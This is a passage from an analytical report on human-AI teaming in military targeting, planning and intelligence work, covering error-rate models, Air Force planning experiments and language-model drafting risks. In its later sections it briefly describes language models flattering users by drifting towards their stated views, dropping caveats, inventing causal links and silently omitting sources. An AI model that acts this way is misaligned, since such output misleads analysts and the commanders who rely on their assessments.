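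Wickens and colleagues object that the nuclear experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect, mainly because the computer system never failed. The fault was in a plant valve, and the system was there to help crews deal with such faults, so more help from a working system would hardly be expected to make them worse at it. The measure of awareness is also questionable, because crews were asked which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With only eight crews, the experiment could have missed a real difference, and it had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during a failure.

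Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. They had already argued, in a response to another researcher, that simple and complex systems differ in kind, not just in degree, so laboratory results poorly predict performance in a control room. They prefer to derive design principles from observing the setting itself. If they are right, their own results are limited too, because a nuclear control room is a poor model of a targeting cell. A reactor has known components and written procedures, and no adversary is trying to disguise those components.

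The objection about the valve seems decisive for tools that make recommendations. The experiment gives some reassurance that trained crews can still handle real-world problems while using a great deal of automation, provided the automation is working. It does not show what they would do if the computer gave them a wrong instruction. The opposing evidence comes largely from students, and Wickens and colleagues call the effect's relevance to real workplaces an open question. A designer would be unwise to treat the effect as a law or to assume that experienced staff are immune to it.

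### How many errors get through

The hypothetical analyst with 1,000 vehicle labels, from the beginning of this report, never rejected a correct one. Real users do, and a simple model can include this. Let p be the tool's accuracy, d the share of its errors that users catch, and w the share of its correct advice that they wrongly reject. The final error rate is then

**(1 − p)(1 − d) + pw**

The term (1 − p)(1 − d) covers the tool's errors that users accept, and pw covers the correct advice that they reject.

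In an invented example, tool A is 90% accurate. Its users don't quite trust it, so they catch 60% of its errors but reject 5% of its correct advice. The final error rate is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 8.5%. Tool B is 95% accurate, and its users rarely question it. They catch 20% of its errors and reject 1% of its correct advice, so the final error rate is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 4.95%.

Tool B is clearly better overall, and all of the improvement comes from users rejecting correct advice less often. Uncaught tool errors make up 4% of cases with either tool, because users of B check much less. If a unit also uses the better tool to handle more cases, as the claims of a fivefold increase in Maven's throughput would imply, the daily totals are as follows.

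| Per day | Tool A, 1,000 recommendations | Tool B, 1,000 recommendations | Tool B, 5,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's own errors | 100 | 50 | 250 |
| Errors that users catch | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| **Errors that get through** | **40** | **40** | **200** |
| Correct advice rejected | 45 | 9.5 | 47.5 |
| Final errors | 85 | 49.5 | 247.5 |

To bring uncaught errors back down to 40 a day, users of B would have to catch 210 of its 250 errors, or 84%. The more suspicious users of A caught only 60% of A's errors. With the same staff and hours, users of B would also have a fifth as much time as users of A to check each recommendation.

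More errors in total may still be worth accepting. At 5,000 recommendations a day, tool B and its users get about 4,750 cases right, compared with 915 for tool A at its lower volume. If the extra 4,000 cases are drone footage that nobody would otherwise have watched, the unit has gained much more information, along with some wrong labels. If they are proposals to attack something, the extra errors are strikes that would not otherwise have happened.

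The model rests on some strong assumptions. In it, every recommendation is either right or wrong, and a user who rejects a wrong one then gets the case right. In practice, she may replace it with a mistake of her own. The model leaves out errors of omission. It also treats cases as independent, but one outdated database can produce a hundred wrong recommendations that all look equally convincing.

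Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that d, the share of errors people catch, depends only on how hard they look. An improved tool will probably get the easy cases right, so its remaining errors will be in difficult ones, such as a vehicle under netting in poor light. People find those difficult too, so d could fall from 60% to 40% even if they put in as much effort as before.

Averages also don't show what happens outside the tool's scope, meaning the tasks and conditions for which its makers built and tested it. Suppose snow reduces tool B's accuracy to 0.60 and its users keep checking it as lightly as before. The final error rate rises to 32.6%, compared with 19% if they checked as carefully as tool A's users do. Light checking adds few errors in ordinary conditions, so a unit may learn how many it can add only when conditions change.

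Some errors also do more harm than others. A harm estimate can account for this by multiplying uncaught tool errors by one weight and rejected correct advice by another. If attacking a water truck is ten times as bad as missing a launcher, tool A causes 0.445 units of harm per recommendation and tool B causes 0.4095. Tool B reduces errors by 42% but harm by only 8%. If missing the launcher is ten times as bad, as it may be for troops within its range, the figures are 0.49 and 0.135, and tool B reduces harm by 72%. Two military units could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same upgrade was worth having.

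### When an update moves the errors

Users can check a tool's output lightly if they know where it tends to fail. An analyst who has learned that her software confuses vehicles in snow can check those images and trust the rest. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues pointed out in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that an update can make this knowledge obsolete. The new version may be more accurate on average but still make the user and tool perform worse together, because it fails in cases where users have learned to trust it.

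An update can make a tool more accurate and still let more errors past the person checking it. In an invented case, 200 of 1,000 images show snow. The old version of the software gets 100 of the snow images wrong and everything else right, so its accuracy is 90%. The analyst checks only the snow images and catches 80% of the errors there, missing 20. The updated version gets 20 snow images and 30 others wrong, which raises its accuracy to 95%. The analyst still checks only the snow images, so she misses four errors there and all 30 elsewhere. The update halves the tool's errors, but the number she misses rises from 20 to 34.

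Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example, the old version was right about 900 images and the new one gets 870 of those right, so compatibility is about 97%. The harm comes from the other 30 images, which the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A more modest update that reduced the snow errors to 80 and introduced no others would be only 92% accurate, but just 16 errors would get past the analyst.

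They propose penalising new errors during training, meaning errors on cases that the previous version handled correctly. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat, so developers have to choose how much accuracy to give up to avoid new errors. Developers also need to know which errors users can anticipate, because there is no point in preserving compatibility with a version that nobody has used long enough to understand, or whose errors followed no pattern that a person could learn.

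The alternative is to tell users what has changed and have them practise with the new version. Makers of civilian products may do little of this. Kahn and colleagues note that drivers often receive new driver-assistance functions through an over-the-air update with written notes and no test. When Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023 over drivers' misuse of its steering software, it issued an update with more alerts and a text summary that drivers could choose to read. The same paper cites a study in which drivers who began with a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other systems that could be less capable. Armed forces, unlike carmakers, can order users to attend training, but analysts who move between platforms may also bring old expectations with them.

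### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than the better of the two, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and results were more promising for tasks that involved creating content. Combining people and AI tended to help when people were better than the AI on their own, but tended to make results worse when the AI was better.

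Over-reliance alone cannot explain this result, because a person who accepts everything a tool recommends does exactly as well as the tool. The pair does worse than the tool only if the person rejects correct advice more often than she catches errors. In the model above, people reduce the error rate only if (1 − p)d is greater than pw. For tool A, they catch errors in 6% of all cases and reject correct advice in 4.5%, so they help. For tool B, the figures are 1% and 0.95%, so they reduce the error rate only from 5% to 4.95%, which hardly justifies the cost of employing them to check.

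As a tool's accuracy rises, people have to be more selective about rejecting its advice to avoid doing more harm than good. At 99% accuracy, a user who rejects 1% of correct advice would need to catch 99% of the tool's errors to break even. Kahn (2025) gives a military example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. When a US Navy catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from a carrier, pilots keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, pilots must stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely.

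The case for leaving people out of the decision is much stronger for a catapult than for targeting. Every launch is similar, the physics is well understood, and a failure is obvious at once. A targeting tool works against people who hide from it, in places its developers may never have seen, so it may be less accurate in use than on a test set. The severity of each kind of error also matters. If a wrong attack is ten times as bad as a missed target, the users of tool B still reduce the expected harm by 18%, even though they barely change the number of errors. Most laboratory experiments count all errors equally, so an average over them can't show whether that reduction justifies the staff needed.

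Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose measuring how far a human-AI pair outperforms the better of its two members, as a share of that member's score. If tool A and tool B are both more accurate than their users, this gain is about 1.7% for A and 0.05% for B. They also propose testing people regularly with the AI switched off to see whether their own skill is declining. In their computer simulation, no way of dividing the work produced a gain until they added a term that let the person's skill contribute to the joint result. Adding that term is close to assuming the answer, and the simulation involved no human participants, but the proposed measurements would be useful in a real unit.

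Recent medical studies suggest why skilled people may still fail to contribute. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (September 2026) describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even in cases where they had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised study in which physicians using a language model to help with diagnosis showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong.

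Both findings are about doctors, not intelligence analysts, and come from summaries in other papers. But if AI support affects analysts in the same way, a commander can't rely on them to ask for a second opinion when they need one, because they may feel as sure of a wrong answer as of a right one.

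## Choosing which tasks to hand to the tool

If commanders can't count on analysts to notice when a tool has misled them, it matters more which parts of a job designers hand to the tool. The usual division of a job into four stages comes from a 2000 paper by the human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who argued that designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The table applies the stages to two invented tasks.

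| Stage | Intelligence task: has a missile unit left its base? | Planning task: where should aircraft go after an attack closes their runway? |
|---|---|---|
| **Gathering** | Request satellite images and collect radio intercepts | Collect runway lengths, fuel stocks and aircraft positions |
| **Analysing** | Count the launchers and compare the number with last month's | Work out which airfields each aircraft can reach |
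| **Choosing** | Conclude that the unit has deployed and propose a warning | Rank the possible plans |
| **Acting** | Send the warning | Send orders to the crews |

An analyst can check the software's count of launchers against the image, but she will find it much harder to notice an image that the software never requested. Automated gathering is therefore riskier than such a routine task seems. Choosing between options can be automated to different degrees. A planning tool can list every airfield within reach, narrow the list to three, or recommend just one. Sending orders to forty crews by hand is slow and prone to typing mistakes, so there is a good case for automating that step once someone has approved the plan.

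Officers often describe the division of work in terms of a "loop". Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the US Air Force team behind a series of planning experiments, explained the terms in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*. A human in the loop helps build the decision. With a human on the loop, the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations, and the person makes some final decisions. Both arrangements are compatible with a promise that a human will always have the last word, but the machine does far more of the choosing when the human is on the loop. The 2014 meta-analysis gives some reason, on thin evidence, to be most careful about automating the choosing stage.

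### Does the task suit the tool?

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a framework in April 2025 for judging what commanders can expect of a decision-support tool. In discussing scope, it says that AI systems tend to fail after a "context shift", when the setting differs meaningfully from their training data. A model trained to count launchers on a base may fail once the unit disperses into a forest, which is when the commander most wants the count.

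CSET also separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. The planning task involves both. Engineers have good models for predicting whether a fighter can reach an airfield 600 kilometres away, given its fuel, load and the wind. But whether the enemy will bomb that airfield next depends on human interactions, for which CSET says we lack accurate models and directly observed data. If the software combines both predictions into a single score for each plan, the planner can't tell how much of the score is a guess about the enemy.

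More data would reduce that uncertainty but could not remove it, because the enemy commander may not have decided yet, or may change his mind when he sees the aircraft move. CSET advises users to treat certainty as impossible on such questions and to keep applying their own judgement.

The framework next covers the data behind the tool. Military data is often skewed by which sensors were available, by deception or by who posts on social media. Suppose satellites photograph the missile base only in the late morning and the unit knows when they pass. It will move its launchers at other times, and a model trained on the images will predict that the launchers rarely move. Data about combat is also scarce. If the unit has deployed only twice before, the model has two examples to learn from. An analyst has the same two, but she can also consider that the unit has just cancelled all leave. CSET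 thinks traditional intelligence methods can be more valuable in such cases because they draw on a richer understanding of the context.

That is plausible, but scarce data is a weak reason to keep a task with people, since they have also seen few wars. A staff officer's forecast of the enemy's next move may be no better than the software's. CSET's questions are more useful for finding the parts of a task where developers can show that a tool works. For example, a headquarters could let software calculate ranges and fuel, and present any forecast of enemy attacks separately so that nobody mistakes the forecast for part of the calculation.

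A tool's training data is hard to assess when the tool has no defined task to compare it with. CSET warns that such tools can confuse operators and lead to misuse, a problem that general-purpose language models make more common. CSET recommends that commanders specify when, where and in what context their staff may use a tool, and prepare to adjust its settings as conditions and their tolerance for risk change.

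### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Designers can also divide the work case by case. Under a deferral rule, the system decides or gives firm advice where it is confident, and passes uncertain cases to a person. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a rule of this kind for yes-or-no questions and tested it on fact-checking. It has four steps:

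1. The tool gives each case a probability, x, that the answer is yes.
2. The designer works out how accurate the tool would be alone. It would choose the likelier answer, so its chance of being right is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. At x = 0.8 that is 80%, and at x = 0.1 it is 90%.
3. The designer measures how often people get such cases right when they see x. This is V(x).
4. If V(x) is at least as high as the tool's own chance of being right, the case goes to a person, who also sees x. Otherwise the tool decides.

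The second step requires calibrated confidence, meaning that the tool's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If it assigns 80% confidence to each of 1,000 answers, about 800 should be correct.

To measure V(x), the researchers recruited 1,501 American adults, who each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for every right answer. They also saw a calibrated probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had produced by adjusting the estimates of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, working without internet access. Where the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, clearly better than the AI alone. Where it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better to accept the AI's answer. Under the rule, the AI therefore decides every case outside that range.

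The researchers then tried five policies on new participants, who together made 80,000 judgements. The table also shows the AI's accuracy on its own. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI advice | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
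| People decide everything and see one of only three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its advice | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |

The deferral rule gave the most accurate results and took less than half as much human time as showing people the AI's probability for every statement. But it beat the AI alone by only 1.6 percentage points, so an organisation would have to decide whether that gain was worth 20 seconds of someone's time per statement. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases made almost no difference, and the gap between 74.7% and 74.9% was not statistically significant.

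Agarwal and colleagues found that people under-responded to the AI, overriding confident answers that were usually right, mainly because they had too much faith in their own judgement. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true, and this overconfidence was especially strong among those who hadn't looked anything up. The researchers estimate that correcting it would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%, but this reduced effort did only modest damage to the quality of their own judgements.

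The case for letting the AI decide depends on these human mistakes. Someone who combined the AI's probability with her own evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI alone, so under the rule she would get every case. Training people to weigh the two better might therefore be an alternative to automation. The training would have to suit the people concerned, because an earlier study, also involving Agarwal, found the opposite pattern in professional radiologists, who judged their own abilities well but gave the AI too little weight. Intelligence analysts may resemble either group.

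### Why the rule doesn't carry over to targeting

A targeting tool can be wrong even when its confidence is high. Suppose it labels 1,000 vehicles as launchers, each with 90% probability, but the enemy has started fitting lorries with dummy tubes and only 600 of the vehicles are real launchers. The designer expects 100 errors and gets 400. The deferral rule sends none of these vehicles to a person, because the tool's confidence is high for all of them. This is an example of what CSET calls context shift, and the rule makes its effects worse by removing the people who might have noticed the dummies.

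Agarwal and colleagues point out that designers can recalibrate a tool as conditions slowly change if they have cases with known answers. Participants in their experiment saw the right answer after every statement. But a targeting cell may never learn who was in a vehicle it attacked, and it learns even less about vehicles it dismissed. An enemy can also change its camouflage faster than anyone can collect new examples.

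A partial remedy is to send people a random sample of the confident cases for a full check. Of 50 vehicles chosen from the 1,000, about five should be lorries if the tool is calibrated. If the analysts can recognise the dummies and find 20, they will know something has changed. The check would take up some of the time that the rule saves, and it would fail if the analysts could not recognise the dummies either.

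The tested rule also counts both kinds of mistake equally, although its designers allow for other objectives. If attacking a lorry is ten times as bad as missing a launcher, and x is the probability that the target is a launcher, attacking does less expected harm only when 10(1 − x) is smaller than x, which means x must be above about 91%. The 69% cut-off from the fact-checking experiment would be far too low. The experiment also differed in that its participants were members of the public and each statement had an answer in an encyclopaedia.

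A tool that approved targets by itself would no longer be a decision-support tool. Designers could still use deferral earlier in the process, perhaps by letting software discard drone footage that almost certainly shows empty desert. Any footage it wrongly discarded would be an error of omission, so this makes most sense for footage nobody would have had time to watch. For proposed targets, a more promising idea is to have analysts judge the uncertain cases before they see the tool's answer. In the fact-checking experiment, withholding the AI's probability in such cases barely reduced performance. Doing the same for targets would give a commander a human judgement that the tool had not influenced.

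### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has been testing how much of the choosing stage software can do. Its experiments, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), bring operators and software developers together for two weeks. They use a model that divides command and control into more than 50 decision points, so that officers can consider whether a person or a machine should handle each one. The first round, in April 2025, covered how to work out which actions towards a given unit or object, such as attacking or resupplying it, are possible, permissible and desirable.

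DASH 2, in July 2025, focused on matching weapons to targets. Six company teams and one military team watched crews work without machine help and then built tools for them. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the tools, developed in only two weeks, produced recommendations in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

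Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) put the gain in speed at about 400 times. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten options, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. A commander would get a set of options about 120 times faster. The factor of 400 appears to compare the time per option, which is less useful to a commander who needs only one good plan.

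More options also mean more to check. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 for each, and nobody can study 300 plans in a fast-moving battle. In one case in DASH 2, only 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, though the Air Force said one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. At 70%, a set of 300 would contain 90 invalid plans. In practice the software would have to rank the plans, and the soundness of those at the top would matter most.

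General Claude gave an example of an unsound plan, in which the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. Such a plan doesn't look absurd, because the weapon exists and can reach the target. An operator therefore has to think of the weather unprompted. The general blamed the lack of time to build in checks and expected later versions to account for such factors.

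### What the 97% figure measures

DASH 3, held in autumn 2025, moved on to the harder task of generating whole courses of action. Operators from the US, Canada and Britain and tools from seven teams worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. In the Air Force's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that 97% of the best system's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of people's plans. The software took less than a minute, while people took around 19. If these results held up in real operations, refusing to use such a tool would waste time and lead to more deaths.

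The Air Force both ran the experiment and evaluated the plans, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The public accounts don't give the criteria for a valid plan or make clear whether the assessors knew which plans came from software. The test would have been stronger if outside officers had scored the plans without knowing their origin.

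The 97% is also the result for the best system only, and the Air Force hasn't published a figure for the others. Picking the best of several results exaggerates how good that system is. If seven equally good tools each produced 30 plans, and each plan had an 85% chance of being valid, the top tool would score about 93% on average by luck alone. The gap between 97% and 48% is too wide to be explained by luck, but a headquarters that bought one of the other tools might see much less benefit.

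Preparation also helped the winner. Operators and software received the same roughly 20 pages of briefing documents and data, but the winning company had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The reported time of under a minute presumably leaves out this work, which someone would have to repeat whenever the guidance or the weapons changed.

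The human score is probably lower than the operators would get in their usual work. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that his team had deliberately taken them outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. They used unclassified substitutes for their usual systems, and they often forgot or misremembered what they had just read. Some of these conditions were fair, since a real war would also give staff unfamiliar problems. The 48% is a reasonable estimate for tired people in a new field, but it is a poor estimate of how experienced planners would do in their own field.

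DASH 3 did not settle the problem with weather either, because limits in the simulation meant people had to introduce weather effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97% figure is therefore little evidence that the software had learned to avoid mistakes like the infrared weapon in cloud. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output) during the experiment. Breaking Defense contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

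None of the public accounts of DASH 2 or DASH 3 gives the share of invalid plans that operators caught. By the formula in the previous section, a user who wrongly rejects 1% of valid plans would have to catch about a third of the invalid ones to improve on a tool that is right 97% of the time. That may be difficult for people whose own plans for the same problems were valid less than half the time, although finding a fault in a plan is often easier than writing a valid plan.

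The official account reports that operators came to trust the tools more. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen was sceptical at first but came to see some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. The Air Force has reason to welcome this. The War Zone recalls an earlier test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. But someone still has to find the other 20% of a plan that is 80% right, and rising trust doesn't show that anyone did. Ohlund himself said that none of the six company tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

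### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the functions from the first three rounds in an experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the means of doing it, and a third added the supporting forces. Henley (2026) reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that software from competing companies could exchange data, and that operators tested the tools' logic with the developers sitting behind them. Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment, and that it could now complete five or six in that time. Some of the gain may have come from the team's week of practice.

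The official account of MASH gives no validity figure. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions. Validity matters more when tools depend on each other's output. If three linked tools were each right 97% of the time, with independent errors that nobody corrected along the way, about 91% of results would be error-free. Over all 13 steps of the planning process, the share would be about 67%. Operators who checked the output between steps could catch some of the errors, but the process would lose some of its speed.

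The Air Force held another round in July 2026, with a crew of Air Force and Space Force personnel and scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed as they worked. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, contains no figures for speed or validity. It quotes Ohlund as saying that the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would be closer to what commanders face, but it will be harder for assessors to score the plans as valid or invalid and for operators to know when to overrule the software.

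## Language models as general-purpose aids to analysts and staff

The Air Force could write test problems for the tools in its experiments because each had a defined job, such as matching weapons to targets. A general-purpose assistant built on a language model has no such job, and in one morning a staff officer may ask it to translate a news report, shorten a regulation, compare two aircraft and explain why a foreign general has lost his post.

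### What changes when one tool answers any question

Developers of an object detector can test it on a few thousand labelled images, find that it does badly in snow and warn its users. A general-purpose assistant is harder to test this way because nobody can list in advance what people will ask it. Its score on translation is a poor guide to how well it explains why a general was dismissed, yet users make both requests through the same interface.

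GAMECHANGER was the Pentagon's search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents. In June 2026 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) began moving its functions into GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform (CDAO, 2026). A tester could have written 200 questions about regulations for GAMECHANGER and looked up the answers. The same test would work for policy searches on GenAI.mil, but it wouldn't cover the questions users can ask there on other subjects, such as Chinese shipbuilding.

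There is still a good case for general-purpose models. In a crisis, people need answers to questions that no developer foresaw. An analyst on a small desk may need help at night with a language she can't read or a statistical method she never learned, and narrow tools built for other tasks would not help her.

Users also lose some of the warning signs they get from other sources. Cloud visibly obscures a satellite image, and a human translator who can't make out a phrase leaves a gap in the transcript. A language model generates text by predicting what is likely to come next, and its sentences can be just as fluent when their facts are wrong.

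Checking a language model's text can take as long as doing the work without it. Suppose an analyst has 40 reports to read at ten minutes each, which would take her six hours and 40 minutes. A language model reads them all and produces a two-page draft with 30 factual statements. If she needs eight minutes to trace each statement to its report and read the passage in context, a full check takes four hours. She still saves time, but she has checked only what the draft contains. To find out whether the model left out an important report, she has to read the reports herself, which takes the full six hours and 40 minutes.

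### From forty reports to a draft

Suppose those 40 reports concern an armoured brigade near a border, and the question is whether it is preparing for an exercise or an attack. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) divides intelligence analysis into marshalling the evidence, building arguments from it and writing a narrative. A language model can help with all three, and different errors can arise during the process.

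A language model can introduce false sources when it gathers evidence. If it cites a report that doesn't exist, the analyst will find out when she tries to open it. A real report from a dishonest informant is harder to catch, especially if three other reports repeat his story and the model treats all four as separate sources. People made a similar mistake before the 2003 Iraq war. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) reports that virtually all US intelligence on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons facilities came from one fabricator, codenamed Curveball. Software would have been valuable if it had traced every report back to him, but summarising the reports would have repeated the mistake.

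A language model can drop caveats when it summarises. One report on the brigade might read, "A source with indirect access, whose past reporting has been unreliable, heard that ammunition trains had arrived." The model might shorten this to "Ammunition trains have arrived." An analyst who checks the report will see the trains mentioned and may be satisfied. If the summary then goes into a weekly digest, its readers will have no way of knowing there was a caveat.

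The way an analyst words her question can bias the answer towards her own opinion. Suppose she types, "What shows that the brigade is preparing to attack?" The model lists ammunition, fuel deliveries and cancelled leave. It leaves out that the brigade holds an exercise in the same place every autumn, because she didn't ask for evidence against an attack. Models can also drift towards a view the user expressed earlier in the conversation, which researchers call sycophancy. She may then take the answer as independent support for what she already thought. She could also ask for the opposite case and get it within seconds, faster than a busy colleague could provide it. But she would still need to know the reports well enough to choose between two persuasive texts.

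Finally, the narrative can link events in ways that no source reported. If the sources report only that border talks failed on Monday and the brigade moved on Wednesday, a draft stating that the brigade moved "in response" has added a motive. A phrase like this is easy to miss in two pages of otherwise accurate text.

### What Directive 203 asks of a draft

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets standards for their analysts' writing in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). According to the government's page on the *IC Analytic Standards*, the director approved the standards in January 2015 and again in June 2023. The directive doesn't mention AI, so a machine-written draft has to meet the same requirements as any other. The table shows four of these requirements.

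| Subject | What ODNI requires | What the analyst has to check in a machine's draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Sources** | Describe their quality and credibility, including access, age and possible deception | Each report exists and supports the statement, and its caveats are still there |
| **Uncertainty** | State how likely an event is, how confident the analyst is, and why | The stated likelihood is one she would defend herself |
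| **Assumptions** | Keep reported information apart from assumptions and judgements | No link that the model supplied appears as reported fact |
| **Alternatives** | Identify and assess other plausible explanations | The alternatives are serious ones, with their best evidence |

ODNI defines "likely" as a 55–80% chance and "roughly even chance" as 45–55%. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that the brigade has received ammunition, and a 70% chance that it will attack if it has. Each estimate is correctly described as "likely", but the chance that the brigade has received ammunition and will attack is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, which is a roughly even chance. A draft that calls the whole sequence "likely" overstates the danger, although it may look like a fair summary of her two estimates.

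Confidence is separate from likelihood, and ODNI forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence. An analyst could write that an attack is likely, and then, in a separate sentence, that she has low confidence in this judgement because most of the information comes from one informant. A language model can easily write such sentences. However, ODNI bases an analyst's confidence partly on her understanding of the topic, and she can hardly vouch for that understanding if she has read only the model's draft.

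ODNI also requires agencies to evaluate their products against the standards. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, a 2018 paper, points out that holding analysts to account in this way depends on making the standards workable. Language models make this problem more pressing, because text generated by a model can pass a review that checks only for a paragraph on alternatives and the approved words for likelihood, even if nobody has weighed the alternatives.

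### When an agent does the whole task

An AI agent is software in which a language model takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as searching a database, opening files and writing a report, without a person directing each step. In an ordinary chat, the analyst sees each answer before she asks the next question, so she may notice an error early. An agent could take the question about the brigade, choose the databases, discard most of the reports it found and give her a finished assessment.

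If the agent searched for only one English spelling of the brigade's name and missed every report that used another, the finished text would not show the omission. A log of the agent's actions would help, but only if the analyst read it and thought of the searches the agent hadn't run.

AI agents can save staff a lot of time. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* covers two that Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, described at a conference in November 2026. One cut a cyber workflow in the Army's 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. The other drafts spot reports, which are brief accounts of an event, and cut the time for each from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The article gives no error rate for either agent, but an officer who spent five minutes checking each spot report would still save more than 13 minutes.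 She may well know enough to spot a mistake, because the report is short and concerns something that has just happened. An assessment built from 40 reports is less suitable for an agent, because she may not know enough about all the material to spot a mistake.

Designers could make the agent stop after choosing its sources and show the analyst the list before it continues. She might then notice that a whole group of reports is missing. Stopping slows the work somewhat, and she has to be at her desk when it happens.

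### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025, at first with a government version of Google's Gemini. CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) promised access for all civilian staff, contractors and military personnel. On 31 August 2026 the department announced that it was adding versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

Use of GenAI.mil has grown quickly. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that perhaps 80,000 people in the department had used AI before the platform launched, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. It passed one million unique users within two months, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By late June it had 1.6 million. Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million on 1 September, in a workforce of about three million.

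Three weeks later, Stanley said that up to two million people were using it each week. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a slightly higher figure. The new models may have drawn in several hundred thousand people, but officials may also have changed how they count. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) gives a smaller figure, which may better indicate how many people use the platform heavily.

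Much of the known use is office work. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, from early 2026, describes users who praised the platform for memos, slides and award nominations, and others who doubted that it could do much more. Hale (2026) reports in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that officials have also spoken of using it to produce reports to Congress. A mistake in an award nomination does little harm, but one in a report to Congress could affect a budget or a law, and the report's readers may not know that a model drafted it.

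At launch, the platform was certified only for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, so an analyst could not have used it for classified reports about the brigade. That may change, because Stanley said in mid-2026 that the Pentagon was looking at higher classification levels (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The language model inside Maven already runs on classified networks.

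CDAO says that Gemini's answers draw on Google Search and that this "dramatically reduces" the risk of hallucinations, but it gives no figures. Some service members told reporters that web results could introduce bad information. Both could be true, because a search may keep a model from inventing facts but also return false information.

With three companies' models on the platform, users can get "a first, second and third opinion", in the words of the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. This helps when the models disagree, because the user then knows to investigate. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models can share errors. If each model were wrong one time in ten and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on only one question in a thousand. But if the user uploads a report from a dishonest informant,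 all three will rely on the same false information.

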